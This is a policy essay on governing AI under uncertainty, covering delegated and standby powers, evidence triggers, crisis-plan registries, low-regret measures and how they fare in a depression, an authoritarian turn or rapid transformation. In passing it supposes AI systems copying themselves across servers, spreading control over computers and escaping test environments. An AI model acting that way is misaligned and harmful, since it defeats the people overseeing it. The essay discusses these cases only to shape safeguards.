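Delegated power lets an agency revise a threshold without a new statute. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, illustrate its value with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the figure in SB 1047 would have required another bill. Earlier drafts had left the definition to a regulator, and Winter and Bullock think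 legislators probably added the cost limit to reassure start-ups. The EU's AI Act delegates more, but its focus on models rather than companies is written into the statute, so switching to rules based on a company's spending would be harder.

Legislators also have to decide how much evidence an agency needs before it uses a delegated power. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All four allowed for change, but none specified what information would trigger it. Kolt and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, since detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. Leaving the trigger unspecified is less attractive when a government wants an excuse to act or to avoid acting.

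A standby power is one that a legislature creates in advance for use only if stated conditions arise. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week of receiving them. American emergency powers are much harder to end. Congress can vote to terminate a national emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as President Trump did in 2019. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

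### Is preparation enough?

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend generously on the ability to regulate later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI, with effects at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
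3. A technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing in a few weeks could sensibly wait for clearer evidence. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, stronger security at AI companies and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. They would spend almost without limit, because they think even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth its cost if it might improve such an important transition. Taken literally, that reasoning could justify nearly any project, including many that compete for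 the same few experts.

Proponents argue that these measures would hardly slow innovation. The Biden administration, for example, proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so even a light measure needs a legal basis that can survive an election.

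Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being enough. Two months after their essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this had already happened. He explains that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures that preserved options, such as transparency laws, because it was unclear what form the risks would take and little else seemed possible. He now considers such measures "not enough". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws alarmed security experts.

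Amodei wants compulsory testing by outsiders, and he wants the government to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The law would have to include protection against political favouritism. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in how legislators write such a law.

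The two positions are closer than they look. Amodei still opposes regulating far ahead of the evidence, and cites Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. Amodei says a company given a fixed list of requirements is likely to spend 95 per cent of its effort on items that hardly matter and find that the list omitted some of the biggest risks. Winter and Bullock also mention Mythos Preview, but they use it to argue for protecting whistleblowers. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the time for binding rules has come, and *Radical Optionality* sets no trigger that could settle this. If Congress had agreed in 2024 to require testing once a model had specified hacking abilities, both sides could have checked whether Mythos Preview had them.

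Whoever is right about timing, a power to block dangerous models is useless without people who can recognise them. Amodei's proposed law would need most of the staff and testing facilities that Winter and Bullock want governments to build.

### Which evidence should trigger which policy?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, separates policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense on only some. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test models, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that advanced AI will arrive soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes that it won't. The report advises governments to state such assumptions openly and say what would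 make them reconsider.

Different policies also need different triggers:

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous ability | The danger begins before anyone sells the model |
| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Skills and infrastructure take years to build |
| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or falling wages appear | Governments can measure these effects directly |

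In the last row, a government can wait for job losses before paying extra benefits, but it needs years to build the system that pays them. If AI displaced workers suddenly, a government that had waited to start building would be too late. Job losses in an ordinary depression would also set off the same trigger, even if AI had nothing to do with them.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners doubt longer timelines. One is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Companies hold most of the data on the second sign, so governments would need to require companies to report it.

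The first sign may already have appeared, depending on how it is defined. If the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time kept doubling at its recent rate, it passed 80 hours, or two working weeks, in October 2026. Someone who required a 99 per cent success rate could reasonably argue that models were still far from the trigger.

Ambiguities like this are one reason the RAND report warns against automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, yet no single milestone dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are reached, and the right response depends on unforeseen circumstances. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use indicators to organise ongoing assessment, not to commit governments to particular actions.

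That is sensible advice for choosing a response, but it lets officials keep assessing and never act. A law could require a decision once a trigger is reached, without specifying what the decision must be. For example, the agency might have 14 days to either act or publish its reasons for not acting.

### Crisis plans on file

A government's response may also depend on what other organisations do. In the registry of crisis plans that Mengesha proposes, each "if-then" plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. A cloud provider might plan to cut off a customer within an hour if the customer's AI began copying itself to other servers. A hospital that used the same service might need six hours to switch to a backup. If both had filed plans, the registry's staff could find the conflict before an emergency.

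Mengesha gives several reasons why companies won't do enough of this voluntarily. A company that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Written triggers limit what managers can do later, and vagueness helps companies bargain with regulators and competitors. False alarms damage a company's credibility, and monitoring systems decay without steady funding. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes.

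The registry would reward good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. But a company might hire consultants to write an impressive plan that its engineers have never read, and receive less scrutiny as a result. Mengesha recognises the danger of plans that exist only for show, and recommends regular exercises. Even a basic registry would need these exercises, along with a set of scenarios, willing participants and a body to review the plans.

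### When the warning comes too late

Adaptation works only if there is time between the warning and the harm. In a rapid transformation, someone could train a dangerous model and copies of it could spread before any signpost changed, and no government could recall every copy. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

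Kolt and colleagues compare the timing of AI regulation to closing borders in a pandemic. Closing borders works best when officials still know little about the disease, and by the time they know a lot it may achieve nothing. The harm from waiting can also grow much faster than the burden of restrictions. If a harmful AI system doubled the number of computers it controlled every day, it would control 1,024 times as many after ten days, while ten days of restrictions would be only about ten times as burdensome as one. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators sometimes act on interim safety tests instead of waiting for the final results.

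Early triggers cause more false alarms, and after several of these, officials may ignore a real one. Grading the responses, as the Schiphol plan does, reduces this problem. An early, weak signal might lead only to extra testing or a two-week delay, while stopping a model for months would require stronger evidence. The milder first step gives the agency time to collect that evidence, if it has already hired people to do it.

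Triggers can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lead the others to relax their safeguards one after another. A law that set minimum safeguards for all developers would prevent this, at least within one country.

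### When nobody is watching

In a depression, a finance ministry might close the monitoring unit first, because it produces only reports. Without monitoring, a planned change would never start, even if the law requiring it remained in force. The Delta Fund offers partial protection because money in a separate fund is harder to divert, though the legislature that created the fund could still divert it.

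Several monitors with different sources of income would be safer than one well-funded agency. A government institute, a university and a foreign partner such as Britain's AI Security Institute could each track the same signposts. Donors and universities might cut their budgets in the same depression, so at least one monitor should have money set aside for several years. Somebody also has to be responsible for using the results. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, which examines the Delta Programme, describes the problem as deciding who should monitor what, when and for whom.

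The law could treat a missing report as a warning. If the agency failed to publish its quarterly figures, another body would have 30 days to produce them, and after that the legislature would have to hold a hearing. Automatically banning new models whenever a report was late would be too drastic, because a budget dispute that delayed a report could then shut down the industry.

A crash can also distort the signposts. Companies would report fewer large training runs, so the danger might seem to have fallen even as bankrupt data centres sold their chips to unknown buyers. Monitors should therefore track chip sales and model abilities as well as the number of reports.

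### When the wrong government inherits the powers

A standby power for AI emergencies might let officials halt a model, seize control of a data centre or order a company to change its software. An authoritarian government would find all of these useful, and it could declare the emergency itself. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend civil liberties in a crisis. He did so by decree after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, and Hitler's government used the decree to arrest its opponents and kept it in force until 1945.

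Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to be punishing an American company with powers meant for use against foreign adversaries. An honest government might need the same kinds of powers in a real emergency. They rely on Congress and the White House to oversee the powers they do support, but White House oversight offers no protection if the president is the one abusing those powers.

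Narrowly worded emergency powers are harder to abuse. A statute could let an agency pause one named model for 14 days, but not seize it, change its answers or demand information about its users. It could also require two monitors independent of the government to confirm that the trigger had been reached, which would make an emergency harder to invent. A longer pause would need a judge's approval. Delegated powers need similar limits. For example, a statute might let an agency change a compute threshold by at most a factor of ten without a legislative vote, so that the agency could not suddenly extend the law to every university and newspaper.

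Expiry dates help only while someone independent decides on renewal. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit. By 1937 the Nazis controlled every seat in parliament, which renewed the act. An expiry date is therefore most useful early, when a government is testing its limits and still needs votes it might lose, so an AI standby power should expire after a year or two, even if no one has used it.

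All these limits weaken the power in a rapid transformation. Two monitors may disagree, and 14 days may not be long enough to understand an unfamiliar model. A legislature could allow a longer pause for a danger that is easy to verify, such as a model that has already escaped its test environment, and keep the shorter limit for predictions about what a model might do.

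## Are some measures worth taking in every future?

A law that changes with events still needs testers, reports and monitors in place before its first trigger. Many researchers think governments should provide these now, whichever background future seems most likely. They argue that nobody can tell which future is coming and that some measures help in every one at low cost, so governments should take those measures first.

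*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six possible strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation. In August 2026 IFP published 23 "low-regret" recommendations. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, likens them to extra moves on a game board in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*.

IFP wants every measure to meet five criteria. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It should cost little, or bring other benefits, if the feared risks never arrive. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. These criteria take into account the possibility of slow AI progress and of abuse of power, but not of a depression.

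The conclusion also needs a third premise, that starting with these measures doesn't crowd out something better. Staff, money and legislators' attention are limited, so even a measure that uses little of them can be a poor choice if it takes the place of a stronger one.

### Conflicting signs about AI progress

Evidence on AI progress is plentiful but hard to interpret. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how far AI will automate AI research.

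Forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI is advancing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The later forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for a government slowing the industry down.

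The first premise therefore holds, but it is easy to take too far. Not knowing which future will come doesn't make all futures equally likely, and a government should move money towards preparing for rapid transformation if evidence that it is coming grows. Nor does uncertainty automatically favour cheap measures. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* also starts from uncertainty, but recommends that national security leaders prepare for hard cases and the trade-offs they would bring.

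### What opposed forecasters endorsed

In November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors issued a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect much slower change. Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft of the statement, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

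They nevertheless agreed on a list of policies. Developers should disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should examine models during and after training. Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers, build up technical expertise and watch for companies making rapid AI progress in secret. Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

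Events in 2026 have overtaken some of the forecasts the two sides shared. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Clark describes a system that had a complete proof of an open conjecture on the third day of a run. A computer program checked the proof step by step and accepted it, and the system then improved the result twice. A run that long also contradicts their expectation that AI would not operate autonomously for long periods until it could match top human experts. They were closer in expecting that automating part of research would speed up the whole only moderately, which fits Epoch AI's findings up to August.

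The policies have aged better than the forecasts, because disclosure and outside testing matter more when AI advances faster. But the agreement is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks. Some of the participants had searched for strongly held disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and found none, so their agreement on near-term policies is not very surprising. They differed mainly about the speed and effects of AI. The statement doesn't address whether the policies would work if the government were bankrupt or ignored its courts.

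In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on aims instead. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with AI systems in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. In a summary for Fudan University under the same title, Yuan (2026) highlights the paper's claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

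Two governments could accept that aim and still disagree about every measure for achieving it. An authoritarian government might also want self-determination for the state but not for its citizens. The condition about human agency therefore requires more than the interest the two governments share.

### Policies sorted by scenario

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine policy ideas by how badly AI disrupts work. Most came from outside economists and policy experts.

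| Scenario | Policy ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Grants for training workers; tax incentives to retain and retrain staff; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate disruption | Help for workers whom AI displaces; taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast-moving disruption | Public investment funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; new taxes, such as a low-rate one on business wealth |

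"Nearly all" refers to scenarios with different amounts of job loss, and some measures in the first group would do badly in other futures. The training proposal would pay employers $10,000 a year to create a trainee position. In a depression, few employers would want trainees even with the subsidy, and in an extreme transformation AI might take over the job before the trainee had learned it. Faster permits, which IFP also recommends, would help companies build data centres that might stand empty after a crash. Anthropic has long campaigned for such permits and would benefit from them, although it also says that taxes on its own business deserve serious study. Closing tax loopholes looks more robust because every government needs revenue, but it would also give a lawless government more to spend.

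Governments may also need to start work on a policy before it becomes useful. Anthropic puts value-added taxes and other new sources of revenue in the last group, but the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* urges European governments to protect their tax bases while labour markets are still stable, because they will have fewer choices in a crisis.

CFG also tested its own recommendations. Seven staff members scored more than forty options against five AI futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement, and the team kept twenty. Hiring AI experts into government did well in nearly all of the futures. But none of the futures centres on a European economic collapse or a European government that is no longer constrained by its courts. CFG also gave priority to options that politicians might accept, so the final list reflects political feasibility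 as well as robustness.

### Four measures in three futures

IFP recommends developer transparency, government testing, whistleblower protection and defences against cyber and biological attack. All four look sensible under continuity, but each has a weakness in at least one other future.

| Measure | Economic collapse | Authoritarian consolidation | Rapid transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer transparency | Reports may go unread | Officials may use confidential reports against critics | Reports soon become out of date |
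| Government testing | Budgets fall, though experts become cheaper to hire | Testers may find models that help with repression | Very useful if testers are already in place |
| Whistleblower protection | Costs little, but staff fear losing their jobs | Courts may not protect anyone | Fewer people see the research |
| Cyber and biological defences | Repairs and stockpiles last for some time | Vaccines are hard to misuse, but network monitoring is easy to misuse | Attacks may outpace new defences |

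Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish their safety frameworks but send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models. If a depression closed the office that read these summaries, nobody else could take over its work. If the courts could no longer restrain the government, its officials might be the only outsiders who knew what each company's unreleased models could do. They could use that knowledge to decide which company to threaten or seize.

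Public reports reduce both problems. Universities, journalists and foreign institutes can read them, and a hostile official learns nothing from them that isn't available to everyone else. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, with exceptions for particularly sensitive information. Exceptions are needed because a company can't safely publish exactly how its model helped someone design a virus. A law could require the company to give such details to a second body as well, perhaps a foreign testing institute, though they could then leak from there too.

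In a rapid transformation, companies might report on time but cover the wrong things. CSET points out that the first transparency laws do not focus on signs that AI is automating AI research, and that governments depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Fist and colleagues want companies to share this information but oppose requiring it, which would leave governments relying on companies' goodwill for some of their earliest warnings.

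Government testing costs very little by the industry's standards. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than that every hour, on average, on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. The bigger drawback is that a bad government might misuse the testers. Fist and colleagues would place some of them inside AI companies, where they might learn which unreleased model was best at breaking into networks. That knowledge would be very useful to a government that wanted to spy on its opponents.

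Recruiting testers is also slow. CFG notes that security clearances for people from industry can take six to 18 months, and by then the models they were hired to test might be long out of date.

Whistleblower protection is inexpensive but depends heavily on courts. An employee who loses their job after reporting a danger may have to sue, which is little help if the employer is bankrupt or judges fear the government. And if AI did most of a company's research, only a handful of people might know about a dangerous project, so the company could easily work out who had reported it.

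Some defences keep working without officials to run them. Software stays repaired after the agency that paid for the repairs has closed, and a vaccine stockpile is useful until it expires. Neither gives a lawless government much extra power. Other defences are riskier. CFG warns that an AI system defending a network becomes a valuable target if someone misconfigures or compromises it, and a government could use the same system to watch its critics.

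### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful AI. They think it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Nonproliferation works only if governments know which models are dangerous, few organisations can make them, and none of those organisations loses a copy. Suppose five companies each hold a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of losing a copy. The chance that none loses a copy in five years is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent.

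Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, requires less foresight. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. This gives governments, companies and individuals many chances to intervene. The effects on society are hard to predict, so institutions need to adapt quickly to surprises. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a stolen American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

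People with very different expectations also favour resilience. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is *not* normal, as defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient without slowing progress. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents are probably inevitable when people add unpredictable AI to complex, tightly connected systems. On this account, resilience becomes more valuable as accidents get worse and spread more easily.

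Others reply that society cannot absorb some harms. Three independent layers of defence that each stop 70 per cent of attacks would together stop 97.3 per cent. That rate would be excellent against fraud, but if 100 groups tried to start a pandemic, two or three would probably succeed.

IFP calls a danger "offense-dominant" if defenders can't develop or deploy a countermeasure in time. It reports that current models can design working viral genomes and greatly outperform human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies a government may consider. If so, a policy's good results in ordinary futures can't make up for leaving such a risk unaddressed. Jackson's argument concerns futures between extreme abundance and extinction, so it doesn't answer this objection.

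Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of this in today's systems. A government could prepare for the thesis being right or wrong by restricting only the AI abilities that defenders can't yet counter, and using the delay to build defences. This would need much less control than a general ban, but someone would still have to decide which abilities to restrict.

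### What low-regret measures can cost

Measures that opposed camps can both accept may be too weak for the danger that one of them expects. The *AI 2027* team's July 2026 plan for joint US-Chinese regulation goes far beyond the joint statement. *Total research transparency would be nice*, from Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as an arms control deal. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the relatively easy measures will be hard to carry out, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for radical ones. This is a good reason to begin with the easy measures, but governments could use them as an excuse to postpone everything else.

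The term "low-regret" can also mislead. IFP uses it for measures that cost little or have other benefits if the danger turns out to be small. In decision analysis, regret also includes the loss from passing over a better option. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. The general programme is worth 5 points in every future, while the specialised one is worth 100 in a rapid transformation and nothing otherwise. If the government chooses the general programme and a rapid transformation follows, its regret is 95 points.

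The general programme does some good in every future, but its regret in a rapid transformation is 95 points, whereas the specialised programme's regret is never more than 5. The specialised programme also has the higher expected value if rapid transformation is more than 5 per cent likely. A measure that helps in every future can therefore fall furthest short of the best option in the future with the highest stakes.

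Stress tests can also undervalue policies that change which future occurs. A test that takes the future as given counts how much a policy reduces the damage from a disaster, but not how much it reduces the chance of one. For example, suppose an AI arms race has a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 points of damage. Robust defences would reduce the damage to 70 points, cutting the expected loss from 20 points to 14. An agreement between the rivals would reduce the chance of disaster to 5 per cent if it worked, and change nothing if it failed. If *q* is the chance that the agreement works, the expected loss under it is 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which is lower than 14 when *q* is more than 40 per cent.

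The answer depends on how much damage the defences can prevent. If they reduced the damage only from 100 points to 95, the agreement would need less than a 7 per cent chance of working to be the better choice. People who think society can absorb the worst harms will therefore tend to prefer defences, while those who think it can't may reasonably choose the agreement even if it will probably fail.

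The AI Futures Project's plan is a bet of this kind. Astral Codex Ten calls the joint regime with China the plan's linchpin, and urges readers to ask whether supporters of other policies have a vision of where everything ends up. But a failed attempt can do harm. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that pursuing the plan could fail to achieve its goals or destroy things worth keeping. If failure raised the chance of disaster from 20 to 25 per cent, an agreement would need a more than 55 per cent chance of working to beat the stronger defences.

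Cheap preparation can improve those odds. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying AI agreements. Hiring more would make a workable treaty more likely without committing any government to one. Such research counts as a low-regret measure, even though its main benefit might be to make a fragile policy possible.

### When every part needs the same court

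Combining several measures gives governments little extra protection if one event can disable them all. Suppose each of four measures has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in one case in 10,000, and adding a fifth measure reduces that to one in 100,000. But if every failure has the same cause, such as the loss of independent courts, all the measures fail together in one case in ten, however many there are.

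Mandatory disclosure, outside audits, whistleblower protection and legal limits on the regulator may all depend on the courts in a serious dispute. A court may have to punish a company for false reports, order it to admit auditors or compensate an employee it sacked, or stop the regulator from exceeding its powers. A government that controlled the courts could weaken all four safeguards without repealing any of them.

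Parts of a package can also depend on the same practical groundwork. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's blueprint for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of obligations. The blueprint's risk evaluations, comparable company reports, outside audits and conditions for government purchasing all have prerequisites that it doesn't state. If the government skips the groundwork, several requirements could fail at once.

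CFG warns against choosing only some of its twenty options because it thinks they work as a system. For instance, its proposed European research institution would need computing power from new data-centre zones. Yet CFG scored the options separately and did not account for how they depend on one another. If an option works only when the others do, the package can be more fragile than the individual scores suggest.

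Measures are safer in combination if they fail for different reasons. Public reports can outlast the agency that collects them, and repaired software still works if judges lose their independence. Before adding a measure, legislators could check what would disable the ones they already have. If most of their safeguards depend on the courts, a vaccine stockpile would protect people in more futures than another right to sue.
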